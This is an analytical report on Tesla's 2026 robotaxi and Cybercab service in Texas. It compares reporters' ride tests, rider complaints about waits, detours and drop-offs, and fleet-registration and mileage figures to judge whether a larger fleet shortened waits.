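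The slow rollout was only one possible reason for Thursday's fall in Tesla's shares. The company had also raised its planned capital spending for the year from $20 billion to $25 billion, and AllMind's *Stock Market Today, April 23* cited both. The shares lost 6.7% over the four trading days after the launch, but the price alone can't show how much of that was due to robotaxis.

The effect of the 12 May Reuters story on Tesla's share price cannot be isolated. The shares often moved by 2% to 4% in a day that spring, enough to hide a modest reaction to one news report. Three weeks earlier, analysts had also already said most of what was in the story about the pace of the rollout. Reuters put Tesla's market value at $1.5 trillion on 23 April and $1.6 trillion on 12 May, so the disappointment after the April call had not lasted.

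### Progress and readiness

Testing a claim of momentum takes at least two measurements made in the same way. Reuters tested Dallas and Houston only in the first weeks of service, and published its Austin checks as a single three-week result. Its findings show how good the service was at that time but not whether it was improving.

Fleet counts are better evidence of whether the expansion was progressing. Robotaxi Tracker's weekly count of driverless Teslas rose from about 17 in late April to 20 in late May, which only weakly supports a claim of progress. At that growth rate, the fleet would double in about four months.

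Percoco's claim of a "material evolution" also largely holds, because Tesla did provide driverless rides in the two new cities, despite the long waits. The main qualification is that one of Houston's first two cars reportedly had a monitor on board.

The Reuters findings undercut the idea that the service was ready to scale quickly. Perry expected Tesla to disrupt ride-hailing, but a passenger going to Dallas City Hall would have saved more than an hour by taking an Uber. Low fares could not win customers from Uber while Tesla's app had no cars available. Tesla could fix the shortage by adding cars, as long as it trusted them to drive without monitors, but more cars would not have shortened the walk from the downtown drop-off points.

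The findings also weaken Percoco's flywheel argument, at least for 2026. It depended on a successful rollout, and a few cars with limited routes could provide only a little of the experience that was supposed to improve Tesla's software. He could still be right, since he gave no timeline.

In December 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that Tesla would have about 1,000 active robotaxis in 2026, up from an estimated 50 to 150, and it repeated the figure in January. To grow from the 42 Teslas that Texas first listed in late May to 1,000 by the end of the year, the fleet would have to double about every seven weeks, far faster than it had been growing that spring.

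### Later views

By June, Nelson was saying that the service had fallen "well short of even our very bearish outlook", according to Insurance Journal. In April, he had thought investors would forgive delays if Tesla proved in a few markets that it could scale. He evidently thought it had not done so.

JPMorgan argued the same month that Tesla was deliberately keeping its fleet smaller than Waymo's, at 84 cars to Waymo's 640. This fits Musk's earlier comments about validating the software before expanding. But riders wait just as long when the fleet is small by choice, and if Tesla held back because it did not yet trust the software, the service was not ready to scale. JPMorgan's argument is therefore more relevant to Tesla's prospects than to the Reuters findings.

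In July, Tesla's shares were down 13% in afternoon trading after its second-quarter results, on course for their biggest fall in more than a year, according to CTech. Barclays complained that Tesla "hasn't met previously laid out targets" and had set no new ones for expansion. But Elluswamy said on the results call that Tesla would eventually open whole states at a time, and Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thought this could make it a major threat to Waymo (Benzinga, 2026).

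The fleet then grew much faster than the spring figures had suggested. The number of cars on the Texas register doubled every four to five weeks from late May, and by November it was well above Morgan Stanley's figure of 1,000, though some of those cars may not have been carrying passengers. Tesla was able to add cars quickly despite the long waits in May, but its launches in Dallas and Houston were not followed by expansion to a dozen states.

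## Did later rides by other reporters show the same problems?

Later rides mostly showed the same problems. Between June and November 2026, other reporters and passengers in Texas also ran into long waits, blocked bookings and drop-offs in the wrong place. Tesla registered many more cars in the state over those months, but nobody appears to have repeated the Reuters checks, so it is hard to say how much the extra cars shortened the waits.

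### Ten rides in Austin in June

A Bloomberg reporter tested the service in Austin on and off for several weeks before publishing the results in June. According to Insurance Journal, the reporter took ten rides and often faced waits of up to 30 minutes, as well as periods when the app showed "high service demand" and would not accept a booking. Reuters had found similar problems in Austin in April. Bloomberg did not count the failed attempts, so there is no percentage to compare with Reuters' 27%.

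Three of the ten rides had a safety monitor in the front seat. With so few rides, the share across the whole service could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

One driverless car the reporter booked from a Tesla showroom arrived but would not start. Its screen showed red bars and a message to contact support, and a remote assistant advised booking another car, which was 13 minutes away. The Reuters story describes no similar failure. Wait estimates don't capture this kind of failure because the car has already reached the rider.

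Cars also stopped across the street or several buildings away from the address, even when there was parking in front. One dropped the reporter off in an alley by a coffee shop and briefly blocked a truck. When the reporter booked a ride from the coffee shop soon after, the same car parked out of sight on a different street.

These misses were much smaller than the 15-minute walks in Dallas, and they look like a different fault. The Austin cars got to the right block but stopped in a poor spot, whereas in Dallas something had ruled out closer stopping places before the car set off. The Austin misses fit Elluswamy's phrase "slightly incorrect locations" and Morgan Stanley's view that the software needed more practice at drop-offs.

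Other riders had longer walks. In April, one posted on X that a robotaxi had let him out a quarter of a mile from where it should have, even though a monitor was on board. On his walk, he saw a Waymo dropping off a passenger where the Tesla should have stopped, so a lack of places to stop can't explain the error.

### Complaints from Tesla's supporters

In August, some of the loudest complaints came from people who liked the company. *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* (Lambert, 2026) described a trip by Reggie Overton, who calls himself a "Tesla Ambassador". The robotaxi estimated that it would take 66 minutes to reach his destination 2.3 miles away, compared with about 46 minutes on foot.

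Support told Overton that the estimate was a bug. The estimate briefly fell to 16 minutes without a change in route, then rose to 57. A support worker could also see the 57 minutes but could not reroute the car, and suggested that he leave a review. Overton's group changed the destination, got out and called an Uber. Tesla announced a refund only after his post had spread widely. Because the group left early, nobody knows how long the trip would have taken.

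Lambert also cited a four-time Tesla owner who had logged a string of missed pickups and drop-offs that were blocks and sometimes miles from the destination. The owner posts as TexasTSLA, so he is Chris Ramos, the Dallas resident who had so much trouble on the launch weekend. He isn't a new witness, but his log shows that he was having the same kind of problem in Dallas four months later.

Overton and Ramos chose to ride and decided what to post. Bad trips attract more attention than uneventful ones, so a post with 630,000 views, like Overton's, is a poor guide to the average ride. Tesla's driverless cars drove roughly 1.6 million miles between late July and the end of September. If passengers were aboard for half of those miles and a typical ride was 6 miles long, that would be about 135,000 rides. A few viral complaints could come from a service that usually worked or from one that often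 failed.

### The Cybercab and the 70-minute detour

Tesla began public rides in the Cybercab on 3 September. Until then, its robotaxis had all been Model Ys. The Cybercab is a gold two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger can't take over in an emergency. Elluswamy said the service was "open to the entire public", according to Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin*, but it was offered only in Austin at first.

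Within two weeks, a Cybercab passenger posted on Reddit that a car had "held me hostage for an hour". Lambert (2026) retold the story in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*. The passenger had booked a ride between a supermarket and the Domain, a shopping district, both in north Austin. The trip takes about 10 minutes by highway. The Cybercab went far south through East Austin and took 70 minutes, and the fare was $20.

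Other riders in the thread suggested a likely reason. Tesla's robotaxis did not use the city's highways, and riders believed they also avoided level railway crossings. The Red Line, a commuter rail line, lay between the passenger and the Domain, so the car seems to have driven alongside the tracks until it reached a bridge.

The railway probably caused more of the delay than the lack of highway driving, which Lambert blamed. The Dallas reporter's car had also stayed off the expressway, but its trip took less than twice as long as the usual drive, while this one took seven times as long. Musk had told investors in April that some cars were too cautious to cross railways, which supports the riders' theory, although Tesla did not confirm it. A similar detour could explain Overton's 57-minute route.

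Passengers could end such a ride early, but according to Lambert, the app showed the price and not the length of the trip when they booked. Someone who compared Tesla's and Uber's fares and waits could therefore still lose an hour on the trip itself.

Two news organisations reported the same problems with Tesla's newer car, the Cybercab. In *I spent an hour riding inside Tesla's steering-wheel-free Cybercab* (2026), Mack DeGeurin of The Verge called the ride "welcomely smooth" but criticised long waits, awkward drop-off spots and hesitant driving. CNBC's Lora Kolodny reported in *Tesla's Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026) that passengers complained about waits, drop-offs in the wrong place and faulty doors.

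### Jeremy Clarkson's two bookings

The British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson booked two robotaxis in Texas for his Sunday Times column, probably in Austin, since the public could not yet ride in a Cybercab anywhere else. Potter summarised the column in November in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*.

One Cybercab stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there, while its onboard assistant kept reporting that it was moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel and request another. Bloomberg's ride in a different model of car had failed in much the same way five months earlier, in June.

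The replacement drove normally at first. Then, by Clarkson's account, it ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there. When it reached the destination, it kept going and notified him that it was looking for a safe place to pull over, but it passed several spots he thought were fine. He wrote that he had been worried for about 10 minutes.

Clarkson writes to entertain, and nobody else has confirmed his claim about the red lights, so it needs better evidence than one column. The trouble with stopping is easier to believe because Ramos's car had also searched for somewhere to pull over, and the Bloomberg and Verge reporters both had trouble with drop-offs.

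### Who enjoyed the rides

Many of the favourable accounts came from people Tesla had invited or people with a stake in the company. The earliest Cybercab passengers were "influencers and Tesla loyalists" at an invitation-only event, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026). Their videos were often more about the car than the taxi service. Basenor's *Cybercab at Launch* described one that toured the cabin and showed how the seats recline. Cathie Wood, whose firm ARK Invest has long backed Musk, called her robotaxi ride in June "remarkable".

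Lowe (2026), a more independent admirer, wrote *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered* for the technology magazine T3. However, Lowe overstated the Cybercab's abilities by calling it a Level 5 vehicle, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, because Tesla's robotaxis work only inside mapped zones.

*Cybercab Wait Times and UX*, from the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, used 7 minutes as the benchmark for a wait. It treated longer waits as temporarily acceptable because demand was high and Tesla still had too few cars in Austin.

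### Nearly 2,000 registered cars

Tesla's registered fleet in Texas, which stood at 59 in early June, grew more than thirtyfold by December. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* gave the total in early September, citing Reuters. The later figures in the table come from the state register, as reported by Electrek, CNBC, IT之家 and two enthusiast sites, Teslarati and Tesla Mag. The Model Y figures for 3 September and 10 November are the total minus the Cybercabs.

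| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | Model Ys | Tesla total | Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 45 | 375 | 420 | – |
| 22 September | 67 | 409 | 476 | – |
| 21 October | 449 | 362 | 811 | – |
| 10 November | 573 | 729 | 1,302 | 1,297 |
| 17 November | 773 | 734 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| 4 December | 1,224 | 734 | 1,958 | – |

Tesla first passed Waymo in registered vehicles on 10 November. Waymo briefly regained the lead, but Tesla retook it on the afternoon of 17 November by registering 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y. In October 2025, Musk predicted "500 or more" robotaxis in the Austin area alone by the end of that year. Tesla did not have that many registered in all of Texas until after 22 September 2026.

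Many of these cars were not yet carrying passengers, so they could not shorten waits. Tesla registered the 200 Cybercabs two days before it started public Cybercab rides in Dallas. IT之家 reported that a video from the previous weekend showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas car park and more on a transporter nearby.

By late November, riders had logged fewer than half of the registered Cybercabs, 518 out of 1,107, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). That comparison is a little harsh because Tesla had added 285 of them on 26 November, leaving riders little time to see them. Without those cars, the share rises to 63%. But a car counts as logged if someone has spotted it even once, so the number working on a given day could be much lower.

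### Were only eight cars working in Austin?

Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that only eight Teslas had been seen carrying riders in Austin in the seven days to 22 September, according to data from Robotaxi Tracker. The number had been between 20 and 40 for most of the year and rose above 100 around the Cybercab launch. Lambert concluded that Tesla had inflated the fleet for the launch.

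He compared the eight with 476 registered cars, but that count covered all of Texas, including Dallas and Houston. Trackers had matched 265 of the 476 to number plates seen on the road, and people had spotted 179 of them in the previous 30 days.

The fall from 100 to eight may also reflect fewer people reporting cars. The tracker depends on sightings, and during launch week Austin was full of Tesla fans filming every ride. Lambert noted that far fewer videos appeared after they left. The tracker would have shown a similar drop if 100 cars had kept running with nobody to record them. Its founder also had to correct another undercount in Austin that year.

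Tesla's mileage suggests that a count of eight cars was far too low. The company put its driverless total at 1 million miles in early September and close to 2 million by the end of the month, an increase of about 37,000 miles a day. A car that averages 20 mph for ten hours covers 200 miles, so Tesla would have needed around 185 cars. The estimate is rough because Tesla may have passed the first million some time before announcing it. The cars were also spread over six cities in Texas and Florida, but Austin had more driverless miles than any other, and eight cars could have covered only about 1,600 miles a day at that rate.

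Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that, a month later, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week. Waymo had about 300 cars in the city earlier in the year. Tesla could hardly have matched their mileage with a few dozen cars, though it may have added many after September. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla.

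The tracker's eight cars are therefore best read as a minimum, and the register's 476 as the most that Tesla could legally have run in Texas without a driver. Neither figure shows how many cars were available when someone opened the app.

### Did more cars shorten the waits?

They probably did, but by less than the size of the fleet suggests, because Tesla also spread the cars over much larger areas. By late 2026 its Austin zone covered about 690 square miles, up from 244 in the spring. The Dallas zone had grown from roughly 24 square miles to 150, and the Houston zone from 24 to 254. Tesla opened Fort Worth on 2 November, with 144 square miles, and San Antonio a week later, with 274.

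The Texas zones grew from a combined area of about 292 square miles to 1,512. In the spring, Tesla had about 56 cars in service there, including those with monitors, or about one for every 5 square miles. If all 1,958 registered cars had been in service in December, Tesla would have had 1.3 per square mile.

The average distance to the nearest free car falls with the square root of that density. If the same share of the fleet were free as in the spring, a 15-minute wait would shrink to about 6 minutes. With only half the registered cars in service, it would be about 8 minutes. More passengers would lengthen both waits, and Tesla's rising mileage suggests it had many more passengers. An average for the whole state could also hide long waits in a new or outlying district.

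Adding cars would not fix the detour around the Red Line or the drop-off in the alley. Larger zones might even make detours more common, because passengers could request longer trips across the city, which the cars must make without using highways.

Around 12 November, Tesla also moved all eight of its driverless markets to 24-hour service. This helped people who wanted a ride between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., hours that the Reuters checks in Austin had not covered, but it may have done little for those travelling in the late afternoon. Tesla could no longer charge and clean the whole fleet while the service was closed, although it could still do most of this at night, when fewer people want a taxi.

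No published wait-time figures from October to December 2026 appear to come from checks like those by Reuters, which involved repeated requests at set times over several weeks. The complaints in CNBC's report date from the Cybercab's first month, when Tesla had fewer than a quarter as many cars registered as in early December. Clarkson's column appeared before Tesla registered its last few hundred cars, and his main trouble was with cars that had already arrived.
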